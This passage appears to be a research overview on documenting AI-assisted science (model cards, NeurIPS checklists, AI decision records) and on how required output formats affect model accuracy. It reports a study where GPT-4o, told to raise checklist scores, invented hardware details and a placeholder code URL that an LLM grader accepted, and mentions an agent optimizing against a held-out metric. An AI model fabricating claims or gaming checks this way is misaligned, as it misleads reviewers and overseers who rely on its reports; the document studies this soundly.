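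The Index also helps to show how readers can miss omissions in a long report. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually ran many tests on their flagship models but often described the methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, although a model trained on the test questions may score well through memorization. A reader could read many pages of scores without noticing that this information was missing. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Readers would easily notice that omission on a short card with a fixed heading for these details.

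A fixed form also takes much less work to survey. Liang and colleagues used a program to go through 32,111 cards, whereas Wan and colleagues needed a year for 13 companies. AI agents helped Wan's team find information, but a person still reviewed every item. Their job was also harder, because they judged whether each disclosure was good enough, while Liang's keyword search could only detect that a section was there.

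But a short card has little room to explain how a test worked, and a reader may need that explanation to know what the score means. The template is also better suited to models with a definite job. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated it with a model that detects smiles and another that detects toxic comments, both of which have purposes that are easy to state. A general-purpose model may write software, give medical information and run experiments, so its developer can't list all of its uses, let alone test the model for every group of users in each.

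More importantly, a free-form report can include an unexpected finding. None of the nine headings prompts the developer to report anything like the Arcadia worker that began optimizing against the held-out metric. The developer could put it under caveats, but only after somebody had looked for it and decided it was important.

Some information may never reach the public in either form. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers how 13 organizations publicly document the effects of their models. It describes uneven progress, while developers increasingly share information privately.

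### The NeurIPS checklist

A conference can reject papers, so it has more power over authors than Hugging Face has over people who upload models. In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every author to complete a reproducibility checklist. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the program and what followed.

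They had good reason to think that papers were leaving things out. In an earlier project, a researcher had tried to reproduce the results of 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5%. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their own results may have been more willing to help, but such a large gap suggests that papers often omitted details readers needed.

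Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to checklist questions such as whether the paper clearly described its algorithm, whether it explained how they had divided the data for training and testing, and whether it defined its error bars, which show how uncertain a result is. They completed the checklist when they submitted the paper and again when they sent the final version.

Nearly all of them (97%) said that they had clearly described their method, and 87% said that they had clearly defined the measures they used, but 36% said that error bars did not apply to their results. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of these papers probably contained experiments for which error bars would have been useful.

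Authors also shared more code. Fewer than half of accepted papers came with code in 2018, compared with 74.4% in 2019. The checklist can't be credited with all of this increase, because NeurIPS introduced a policy at the same time that expected papers on new algorithms to come with code. The practice was also spreading elsewhere. At ICML, another large conference, 67% of accepted papers had code in 2019 after the organizers strongly encouraged it.

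Reviewers did not always confirm authors' checklist answers. About 40% of authors reported providing code with their first submission, and at least one reviewer agreed in 71.5% of those cases. In the other cases, the authors may have answered wrongly or the reviewers may have missed the code. Even when reviewers reported that code was available, fewer than half said they had looked at it (2,255 of 5,298). Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for evaluating the paper.

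Papers with more "yes" answers tended to be accepted more often. This may only mean that careful authors write better papers, but an author who notices the pattern has a reason to answer "yes" whenever it is arguable. Pineau and colleagues did not measure how accurate the answers were, and they conclude that they have no firm evidence that the program improved the papers.

The same program included a more demanding check, in which volunteers tried to reproduce the claims of accepted papers. Participants, many of them students on university courses, signed up to check 173 papers. Their reports were much more informative than a completed checklist, and the organizers found that most could not be reduced to a single reproducibility score. For instance, a paper's main result might hold only with settings that the paper did not mention.

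### An AI checklist assistant

By 2024 the NeurIPS checklist had 15 questions, and authors had to justify each answer in writing. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that authors could use to check these answers before the deadline. The assistant used GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old.

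The assistant handled one question at a time, giving GPT-4 the author's answer and justification, the conference's guidelines for that question and the paper's text. GPT-4 looked for discrepancies, suggested improvements and gave a score. Authors saw the written feedback, marked green if there was no significant concern and orange if something needed improvement. The conference's reviewers did not see any of it.

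Authors volunteered 184 papers and sent some more than once, for a total of 234 submissions. The assistant gave every submission orange marks on at least eight questions, and more than half received them on 12 or more. The colors therefore gave authors little help in telling serious omissions from trivial ones, although the written comments were more specific.

Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something in response. The share with a favorable view of its usefulness had been about 20 percentage points higher beforehand. The most common complaints were inaccuracy (20 of 52 responses) and excessive strictness (14). In one case, the assistant treated a thought experiment as a real experiment and asked for details of the setup. In another, it classified a study as involving human subjects because the paper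 discussed interpretability.

It is less clear whether the papers improved. Of the 35 survey responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned better justifications on the checklist, while only six mentioned adding details about experiments, datasets or computing resources. Authors who submitted a paper twice usually rewrote many of their justifications, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Some of these authors may also have improved the paper, but much of their effort apparently went into the checklist. The trial had no control group, so nobody knows what authors would have changed without the assistant.

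Goldberg and colleagues then tested what might happen if a conference used such an assistant to judge authors. They gave the checklist answers to a second model, GPT-4o, and told it to rewrite the justifications to earn better scores without changing the paper. It had three attempts and received the assistant's feedback after each. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

GPT-4o invented some of the new justifications. It described computer hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and made up a placeholder web address for a code repository. The assistant gave these answers full marks. Goldberg and colleagues do not report how much of the overall gain came from inventions and how much from clearer wording, so the experiment doesn't show how often cheating would raise a score. It does show that an author could get a higher score from this checker by changing only the form.

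A current model would probably be better at noticing hardware that the paper never mentions. The web address is even easier to check, because a program can open it, which the assistant did not do. But a research agent usually writes both the paper and the checklist, and could put the same false statement in both. A checker that only compares the two texts would miss it, and would need a log that the agent did not write to catch it.

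### Recording what AI decided

Journals now face a related problem with human researchers who use AI. Many ask authors to disclose AI use, and they are still revising their rules. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), by the journal's staff editors, explains one recent update.

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, published in *PLOS Biology*, argues that AI disclosure statements miss the most important information. Authors disclose that they used AI but not which choices it shaped, even though AI systems now help researchers decide what to study. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record of these choices as they work, so that others can check them.

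Suppose a biologist asks a model which of several proteins to study, follows its advice, and later uses it to edit the paper. The biologist could truthfully disclose that AI helped with "ideas and editing". A reader with a decision record could learn that the model had picked the protein, and could then ask whether it had overlooked a better candidate.

It also matters when researchers record their use of AI. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* points out that a researcher may use AI informally at many stages of a project and be unable to reconstruct it all at the end. Recording it at the time also leaves less opportunity to tidy up the story afterwards.

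Current papers seem to contain very little of this information. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models between 2024 and 2026. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested, or which of its suggestions the researchers had accepted, revised or rejected. The reviewers have a reason to find a gap because they are promoting their own recording protocol, but their result matches Trattner's complaint.

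Neither proposal comes with evidence that a decision record would make errors easier to find. Someone would also have to decide which decisions are important enough to include. A human researcher might make a handful of important decisions with AI in a month, but a research agent makes almost all of its decisions itself, and a list of thousands would be little easier to read than the raw log.

An international group is trying to agree on a common format for disclosing AI use in research. It has planned three rounds of consultation, with support from publishers and research organizations (The Scholarly Kitchen, *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*, 2026). The International Science Council's consultation document (2026) favors a structured core so that papers can be compared, with room for free description because fields differ so much. Researchers would report what they used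 AI for and how it may have influenced the results. They would report more when AI replaced their own judgment than when it gave minor assistance, which might keep disclosures to a reasonable length.

The European Commission's guidance is more general. The October edition of its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) treats transparency and disclosure as necessary for trust, and holds researchers and their institutions accountable for work that AI helped to produce. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission presents them as a way to apply existing principles of research integrity rather than a separate standard for AI-assisted work. Institutions can adapt them to their fields and are supposed to keep any demands proportionate. The Commission's accompanying notice, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research updated*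 (2026), adds that the new edition covers AI agents, whose growing autonomy makes oversight and accountability more important.

According to Humboldt University of Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines*, the Commission's revised guidelines also tell researchers who use AI to verify cited sources, factual claims and the content of summaries, and to be open about their use of AI when they work with third parties. Readers can't tell whether a researcher followed this advice carefully unless the paper also records which claims the researcher checked and against what.

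## Does asking for a structured answer make a model reason worse?

A model that must answer in a fixed format often has to fill in the fields while still solving the problem, unlike a researcher completing a CONSORT checklist or a model card. In experiments since 2024, this has often lowered smaller models' accuracy on math and logic questions by several percentage points. Most of the drop disappears if the model can reason freely first, and some newer models show almost no drop.

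### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and on everything it has written so far, and the software then picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the pick. The software keeps track of how far the text has got in the required format and works out which tokens could legally come next. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one:

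new p(x) = p(x) × v(x) / Z

Here p(x) is the model's original probability for token x, v(x) is 1 if the format allows the token and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the total original probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose a field must hold a number, and the model gives 60% to the word "The", 30% to the digit 4 and 10% to the digit 5. The filter removes "The", so Z is 0.4 and the digits rise to 75% and 25%, which leaves 4 still three times as likely as 5.

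The order of the fields can matter even more than the filter. Take a worker who earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours, 1.2 times as much for overtime, and works 45 hours. A developer might require a reply with two fields:

`{"reason": "...", "answer": "..."}`

If "reason" comes first, the model can use that field to work out that the ordinary hours pay $400 and the overtime pays $60. Both numbers are then in the text when it reaches "answer", and it only has to add them. If "answer" comes first, the model has to write 460 before it has written any of the steps. It may still write a neat explanation in the "reason" field, but the answer is already fixed, so it may simply be justifying a wrong number. Models that reason in a hidden scratchpad before their visible reply can avoid this problem.

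### An early finding and a rebuttal

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic tests in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, using small models that are now well out of date. They used three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, and averaged the results over nine wordings of each prompt. Sometimes they only asked for JSON, and sometimes they switched on "JSON mode", a setting they took to be a kind of constrained decoding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on grade-school math problems and on choosing a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases.

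| Task and model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Math, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Math, Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Diagnosis, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| Diagnosis, Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Math scores mostly fell, while diagnosis scores rose. Tam and colleagues suggest that a strict format helps with classification because it narrows the possible answers, whereas a free-text reply can stray. The worst result was on a puzzle that required joining the last letters of several names. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 56.7% of these in free text and 1.8% in JSON mode, where all its replies put the answer before the reason.

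Malformed JSON helps explain some of the other losses. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on the math problems, but about 60% of its JSON replies contained errors that stopped a program from reading them. Nearly a quarter of Llama 3 8B's replies were also malformed when the prompt merely asked for JSON, which may be why that model did better in JSON mode. Such errors don't explain every loss, since GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost none and still lost accuracy. But GPT-3.5 Turbo got 74.7% of the math problems right when the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields, so JSON punctuation by itself did little harm.

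The best-known reply came from Will Kurt of .txt, a company that sells structured generation. In *Say What You Mean*, he objected that the free-text and JSON-mode prompts were not comparable. One of the JSON-mode prompts for the letter puzzle included the instruction "You must use the tool", but didn't describe the tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt wrote a new prompt that showed the fields and gave a worked example, then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B. Structured output did slightly better than unstructured output on all three, with 78% against 77% on math, 77% against 73% on the letter puzzle and 44% against 41% on tracking swapped objects.

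Kurt was right about the prompt, so the worst JSON-mode scores aren't good evidence that structure itself harms reasoning. The rerun is weaker evidence that structure improves reasoning, because it used one small model and the four-point gain on the letter puzzle amounts to about six of 150 questions. Kurt also has a commercial interest in the answer. More importantly, the letter-puzzle comparison used the same JSON prompt with the filter on and off, so it measured the effect of enforcing a format that the prompt had already requested. Tam and colleagues had mainly asked whether a model does worse with a format than without one.

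Tam and colleagues' own test of GPT-4o mini gives Kurt some support. With a newer tool that enforced the fields as well as the JSON syntax, the model scored 91.7% on math, compared with 94.6% in free text. On the letter puzzle, it did slightly better with the tool than in free text. These differences are far smaller than the ones that started the dispute.

The effect may also depend on the model's training. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. It often hurt instruction-tuned models on generation tasks, though not on classification tasks. They attribute the harm to the constraint pushing these models away from natural language and into wording to which they assign a lower probability.

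### Matching the prompts

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues at American Express (2026) tried to settle the matter with better-matched prompts. They gave GPT-4o eight tasks, including math, letter puzzles, credit decisions and judging whether code would compile. They asked for the reply in ordinary text or in a format that programs can read (JSON, XML or YAML). Every prompt asked for the reasoning before the answer. They also varied the role that the model had to play, such as a math teacher, a chef or a detective, to check that a result did not depend on one wording.

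They then compared right and wrong answers to the same questions in different formats, and reported no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of task and format, each counted once at the 5% significance level and once at a looser 10% level. Format had a detectable effect at either level in three of the 24 pairs. JSON lowered accuracy on tracking swapped objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML lowered it on the code task from 83.1% to 79.1% but raised it on the letter puzzle from 94.0% to 97.7%. Only two of these results passed the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests.

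GPT-4o apparently lost little or nothing on these tasks when it could reason first. But the claim of no causal effect is too strong, because a test can miss a real difference. One task had only 40 questions, and GPT-4o got 25% of them right in text and 33% in JSON, a large gap that was not statistically significant. On other tasks, the model scored so close to 100% that a format could not have helped it much.

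The result also did not hold for every model. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o's successor, fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on the swapped objects when they asked for JSON. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 84.1% to 60.3% on math, even counting only the questions it answered in valid JSON. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it replies, showed no effect on the three tasks they gave it.

### The request or the filter?

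Much of the research after Tam and colleagues tried to fix the filter. The filter checks only whether the next token is legal, not whether the full reply will be sensible, so it may push a model into a reply it would rarely have written otherwise. In principle, software could choose among complete legal replies in proportion to how likely the model was to write each one. Doing this exactly takes too much computation, so several groups have worked on approximations.

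In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested whether the filter was the cause of the worse reasoning. They gave ten models, six with weights that anyone can download and four available only through their developers' services, 500 competition math problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a markup language that many scientists use to write papers.

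The researchers counted a correct answer as correct even if its formatting was broken, because they wanted to measure reasoning, not formatting. Their first scoring program missed correct math answers that appeared inside markup. When they replaced it with a model that judged whether two answers were equivalent, the average loss on math shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6.

For the open models, they made 144 comparisons with free-form answers on the three reasoning tasks, half with the filter on and half with it off. Structured answers were significantly less accurate in 72 of these and significantly more accurate in four. Of the 72 losses, 40 were on math, 26 on the logic puzzles and six on the science questions, with 48 comparisons per task. The science set was much smaller, though, so a real loss there could easily fail to reach significance. Qwen3-32B, for example, lost roughly as many points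 on science as on the logic puzzles.

The team then kept the prompt the same and turned only the filter on or off. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect appeared when the prompt asked for the format, even without the filter. In the other three, it appeared only with the filter on. On average, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points, and the filter lowered them by 1.6.

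Across all the single-reply tests of the open models, the filter raised the share of replies in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free form. An overseer who received the filtered replies would see that nearly all were correctly formatted and would have no hint that more of the answers were wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which deals with small models, treats a wrong answer in a valid schema as a bigger concern than invalid JSON.

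A request for structure could plausibly make a model reason worse by shortening its reply, because a model that writes out fewer steps has less to build on. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick compared structured and free-form replies to the same questions, about 110,000 pairs in all, and found that the structured reply was shorter in 71% of them. Right answers turned wrong least often when the two replies were about the same length, and more than 40% of the time when the format had shortened or lengthened the reply most. However, the evidence is a correlation, and hard questions may both change the length of a reply and produce more mistakes. Some answers would also have changed if the team had asked the same question twice, because the models sampled their replies at random.

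Writing also got worse when five models wrote assignments directly in LaTeX. A judge model scored the results 4.8 to 15.7 points lower, out of 100, than the models' free-form writing. The markup itself might have lowered the scores, so the team removed it and had the judge score the text again, but the scores hardly changed. No people checked the judge's scores, and LaTeX was the only format tested. Still, the finding matters for research agents that draft papers in LaTeX from the start.

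The closed models did much better. GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four, lost 5.2 points on average without the filter. GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost little or nothing on any task, and on average gained between one and three points. The team could not tell why, since the developers do not publish their training methods. Perhaps a format does harm only when a model has little spare capacity, as *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues.

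Even a newer model can fail badly with the filter on. GPT-5.4 nano solved 88.9% of the math problems in free form, but its score fell by 59 points when the filter forced it to write XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. With the same prompt and no filter, its score fell by less than three points, and it did not fall at all when the filter enforced JSON. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick suspect that OpenAI trained the model to produce structured output mainly in JSON.

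Later work has not settled how much harm the filter does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three open models and found that asking for JSON changed accuracy by between -5.7 and +3.4 points. Adding the filter lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B but by 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The filter was a larger problem than the request in these tests, so a developer can't assume that the average from *The Format Tax* applies to a particular model.

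Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue almost the opposite in *Constrained Decoding*, and offer a proof for the case where the model has finished reasoning and only has to write its answer. At each token, the filter divides the probability of the correct continuation by Z, the total probability of the tokens the format allows. Since Z is never more than one, the probability of writing the correct answer cannot fall. In their experiments on 11 open models, the filter matched or beat unfiltered output when the prompt and expected format were the same.

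The proof is sound, but it applies only when the reasoning is taken as given. Nguyen and colleagues agree that the filter could help or hurt when it also constrains the text in which the model reasons. They also count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it, so their result includes the benefit of making answers extractable, which *The Format Tax* deliberately left out.

The proof also assumes that the format permits the right answer, and a designer can get this wrong. Kurt's template for the letter puzzle allowed exactly four letters, because each puzzle supposedly listed four names. Yuan and colleagues later corrected the official answers to five of the 150 puzzles, in which names such as "Jorge Luis" brought the total to five words. The corrected answers all have five letters, so Kurt's template would have prevented the model from writing any of them.

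### Reasoning first, formatting second

If models lose accuracy because they reason and format at once, two-pass generation should avoid most of the loss, because the first prompt does not mention a format. Tam and colleagues found that this method gave almost the same accuracy as free text for most of their models. In *The Format Tax*, two-pass generation did significantly better than single-pass structured answers in 42 of 72 comparisons on the reasoning tasks and worse in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points.

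Writing freely and converting the text to LaTeX afterwards also helped on writing tasks, though less completely. Qwen3-32B lost 0.5 points this way, compared with 6.8 when it wrote directly in LaTeX. Qwen3-8B lost 6.1 points, compared with 13.7.

Two-pass generation needs a second call to the model and roughly twice as many tokens. The second call can also damage a good answer. On the logic puzzles, Qwen3-8B scored 36 points below free form when the conversion prompt described LaTeX but gave no examples, and about three points above free form when the prompt also gave examples.

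OLMo 3.1 32B scored eight points higher on the science questions after the second pass than it had in free form. This gain is a little suspicious, because a faithful conversion should leave accuracy unchanged. The second call may have solved some questions again, or turned vague replies into definite choices that the team could score. A structured record made in a second pass may therefore not match the work it is supposed to describe. Keeping the original reply next to the record would at least let an overseer compare the two.

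Hidden reasoning achieves a similar separation in one call. The model thinks in a scratchpad, then writes a formatted answer that can draw on everything there. With hidden reasoning, scores rose in 43 of the 72 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, but fell in 11. The models seemed to think little about the format, since at most 3% of scratchpad sentences mentioned it.

Eight of the 11 losses were on logic puzzles. Hidden reasoning could lower scores on these puzzles even when no format was required. For example, OLMo 3 7B's free-form score fell from 69.3% to 51.7% with thinking switched on. The team capped replies at 8,192 tokens, so some models may have reached that limit before answering. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a similar problem, in which an early score for Qwen was implausibly low because the model's thinking had been cut off.

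Hidden reasoning did not prevent the loss in writing quality. Qwen3-32B lost 8.4 points when it wrote in LaTeX with thinking on, more than it lost with thinking off. The model may be able to work out a number or a multiple-choice letter in its hidden reasoning, but the quality of an essay depends on sentences it still has to compose inside the markup. This is a guess, and the team did not test it.

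A simpler remedy is to start the template with a free-text reasoning field. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system for logic problems that puts one before every goal, derivation and verdict. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and slightly higher on the others. The system also accepted malformed output and corrected it afterwards, though only 34 of 4,085 replies needed correction. But the templates in *The Format Tax* also had a reasoning field before the answer, and the open models still lost accuracy. Describing the format in more detail or adding examples did not remove most of that loss either.

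### When a template helps

Some models did better with a template, most clearly on logic puzzles where they had to use a list of clues to match several people with their attributes. GPT-5.4 nano gained between 7 and 14 points when asked for a structured reply, depending on the format. The team read 100 randomly chosen puzzles that this model had solved only with a template, and another 100 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Most of the free-form failures were real errors of deduction, so the gain did not come from easier scoring. The template apparently made the models work through the clues more reliably.

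In free form, for example, Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start by drawing and filling in a table before it had considered all the clues, and an early mistake then spread through the rest. The JSON template had no place for a table, and its reasoning field led the model to take the clues in order.

About 16% of OLMo 3.1 32B's free-form replies to the puzzles were bare guesses, and a template with a reasoning field made it write out some reasoning. When the team excluded those guesses, most of the template's benefit disappeared. SmolLM3 3B gained on the science questions because its free-form score, 22.9%, was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A template that limited it to the valid letters moved its score closer to chance without improving its reasoning.

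A template therefore seems to help when it replaces a model's poor default approach with a better one, which the designer has to know in advance. That is easy enough for a puzzle that careful deduction always solves. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that formats restricting the reasoning itself raised accuracy only when they enforced good steps.

### From test questions to research

The loss could be smaller or larger in a research project than in these tests. Each test question allows one reply and usually has one right answer, and the model can't run code to check its work. The Arcadia agents could see whether their scores improved, so they had chances to catch the kind of mistake that would have ruined a math answer. But an unnoticed mistake in an early experiment could distort all the work that follows.

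The templates were also simple. Most had two fields, while a research record might have dozens, some nested inside others. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick expect real applications to lose more accuracy than their tests did, because real schemas contain errors and ambiguities. They expect smaller losses on simple extraction, which makes up much of a research record. Copying the number of random seeds from a log or pointing to the row that supports a claim takes little reasoning. A field for what the results imply is closer to the writing assignments, and an agent should probably reason through it in prose before filling it in.

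Accuracy also doesn't measure how a format affects the variety of answers to questions with many good ones. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word" and asked for the answer either as a plain word or in JSON. In JSON, the share of "Pick a word" answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all 31 prompts, answers moved modestly toward the most common choice. Enforcing the format, rather than only asking for it, added almost nothing to the effect.

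The narrowing varied by model and format. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when considered individually, all toward more common answers, and some of the most distinctive models narrowed the most. XML had about the same effect as JSON. YAML and CSV had no clear effect overall, and plain square brackets made the answers slightly more varied. Parikh suspects that the narrowing comes from training models to use software tools, which usually take input in JSON or XML.

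Research agents often pass ideas to one another or to other programs in JSON. If the same narrowing applies to hypotheses, a group of agents would propose fewer different ones, and an accuracy test would not detect the loss. The result may not carry over, because naming a tree is very different from choosing an experiment, and a common choice is not necessarily a bad one. A designer could ask for ideas in prose and convert them to JSON afterwards, but Parikh did not test whether that restores the variety.

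## Do stronger models still lose accuracy to a required format?

The newer commercial models in *The Format Tax* lost little or no accuracy when they had to answer in a fixed format. Better models may no longer have this problem, or the questions may have been too easy to expose it. Hengxin Fan argues for the second explanation in *Capacity, Not Format*. Fan's hypothesis is that a model has to divide a limited capacity between solving a problem and keeping the format valid, which means closing brackets, escaping quotation marks and filling in fields in order. An easy problem leaves enough capacity for both, but a problem near the model's limit leaves too little, so the reasoning suffers and accuracy drops sharply.

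### A long schema and its prose twin

Fan gave four models 100 grade-school math problems and 100 competition problems from the hardest level of a standard collection. On the grade-school problems, asking for JSON changed no model's score by more than four points. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the competition problems. Most figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Short free-form prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Long JSON schema |
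|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | not reported | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The middle column, the prose prompt, is the main control. It required the same content as the JSON prompt but under plain headings, because producing the extra content might itself lower accuracy. The free-form prompt was a single line telling the model to think step by step. The JSON prompt ran to 1,774 characters and required the model to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit and role, name likely pitfalls, check each step and suggest another way to verify the answer. GPT-4o-mini lost 8.6 points when it had to supply the extra content and another 19.4 when it had to put that content into JSON. Sonnet lost almost nothing either way.

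Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate in free form, so accuracy alone cannot show how much spare capacity a model has. Fan instead compares the length of their answers. On the 77 problems both models solved, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Shorter answers are a reasonable sign of spare capacity, though a model may write briefly for other reasons.

The evidence that a required format doesn't hurt Sonnet's accuracy is also weaker than it looks in the table. In a related experiment, Sonnet scored 93% with the long schema, but 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test later. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. That may be right, but users of the long schema would still get worse answers.

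### Cut-off replies

Most of Haiku's loss came from a limit on reply length. Fan had capped replies at 2,048 tokens, and with the long schema 49 of Haiku's 100 replies hit the cap, of which 45 were wrong. An unfinished reply could still yield an answer because the scoring program took the last number in the text when it could not read the JSON.

Haiku scored 81.7% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 84.0% with 8,192. The loss shrank from 36.2 points to 4.7. Haiku now did slightly better in JSON than with the detailed prose prompt, which was apparently tested under the original cap. These results show little sign that JSON itself made Haiku reason worse. Fan counts running out of tokens as one way of running out of capacity, but a developer can fix it by changing one setting.

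GPT-4o-mini's results are much better evidence for the hypothesis. None of its replies hit the cap, and quadrupling the cap only raised its score from 34% to 36%. Fan read the model's long-schema answers to the 25 questions it got wrong in that format but right in free form. The model skipped part of the reasoning in eight, took a wrong approach in eight, and made an arithmetic error in seven.

But the hypothesis does not fit all of this model's results. In free form, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of a set of puzzles about tracking swapped objects, and it lost 24 points on them in JSON. GPT-4o solved only 56% of the hard math problems in free form and lost 12 points in JSON. If free-form accuracy were a good guide to spare capacity, GPT-4o should have lost more than GPT-4o-mini.

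### Two results for Haiku 4.5

Haiku's large loss seems to contradict *The Format Tax*, in which the same model did slightly better with JSON. The two tests differed in several ways:

| | *The Format Tax* | *Capacity, Not Format* |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 500, of mixed difficulty | 100, from the hardest level |
| Free-form accuracy | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| JSON schema | Reasoning and answer | Long and nested |
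| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Change when the prompt asked for JSON | +1.1 points | −36.2 points |

Difficulty cannot explain the conflict, because Fan also tried shorter schemas on the hard problems and Haiku lost no accuracy with them. In that experiment, Haiku scored 86.0% in free form, 90.3% with only a reasoning field and an answer field, and 86.0% with a schema for an approach, a list of steps and an answer. Its score fell to 55.3% only with the long schema.

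Most of Haiku's heavy accuracy loss occurred because the long schema made replies run into the token limit, so it required both the schema and the limit. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick used neither, so their results are compatible with Fan's. The long schema itself may have caused the remaining 4.7-point loss, but so may the extra content it required, or chance. The scoring also differed. *The Format Tax* used a model to judge whether math answers were equivalent, while Fan required an exact match. This difference probably matters much less than the cut-off replies.

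GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy with longer schemas even when its output wasn't cut off. It scored 58.3% with two fields, 47.1% with the list of steps and 36.3% with the long schema. A very short schema can also lower accuracy if it leaves no room for reasoning. GPT-4o scored 17% when it could return only an answer, and 59% when Fan added a reasoning field.

### How much does reasoning first recover?

Fan also told the models to solve each problem in ordinary language and then write JSON, all in one reply. The recovery formula gives the share of the lost accuracy that this restored:

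recovery = (D − S) / (F − S)

F is accuracy in free form, S is accuracy when the model reasons inside the JSON, and D is accuracy when it delays the JSON until it has finished reasoning. The bottom of the fraction is what the format cost, and the top is how much of it the model got back. For GPT-4o-mini:

(56.7 − 37.4) / (59.6 − 37.4) = 19.3 / 22.2 = 87%

For Haiku, the same calculation gives 27.7 / 34.7, or about 80%. For GPT-4o, it gives 16.3 / 11.0, or 148%, because GPT-4o scored higher with the delayed format than in free form. A recovery above 100% means that the new prompt did more than restore the accuracy lost to the format, or that chance affected the scores. Fan suggests that splitting the work into two phases helped GPT-4o reason.

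The delayed prompt also had a much shorter schema, with just a restatement, a list of steps and an answer, so some of the recovery may come from the shorter schema. Shortening the schema was apparently enough for Haiku, which scored 86.0% with a similarly short schema and no delay, compared with 82.0% with the delayed format. GPT-4o-mini probably benefited from reasoning first, since it scored 56.7% with the delay and 47.1% with the short schema alone.

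GPT-4o-mini did worst when it was forced to make a tool call, sending its answer straight to a program without writing any reasoning first. It solved 10% of the problems this way, compared with 60% in free form. When it could answer in one turn and submit the result in another, it solved 59%. Research agents make tool calls constantly, so developers should check that the agent can reason before each one.

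### Opus 4.7 on competition math

Fan claims that even leading models lose accuracy when they must follow a set format. The main evidence is a test of Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from the 2020 to 2024 AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition. Opus solved 128 (96.2%) in free form and 121 (91.0%) in JSON. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

This difference is not statistically significant. Only the problems on which the two formats gave different outcomes can help to tell them apart. Opus solved ten problems in free form but not in JSON, and three in JSON but not in free form. If the format made no difference, each of these 13 problems would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as ten to three, in either direction, is

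p = 2 × (286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 2¹³ = 756 / 8,192 ≈ 0.092

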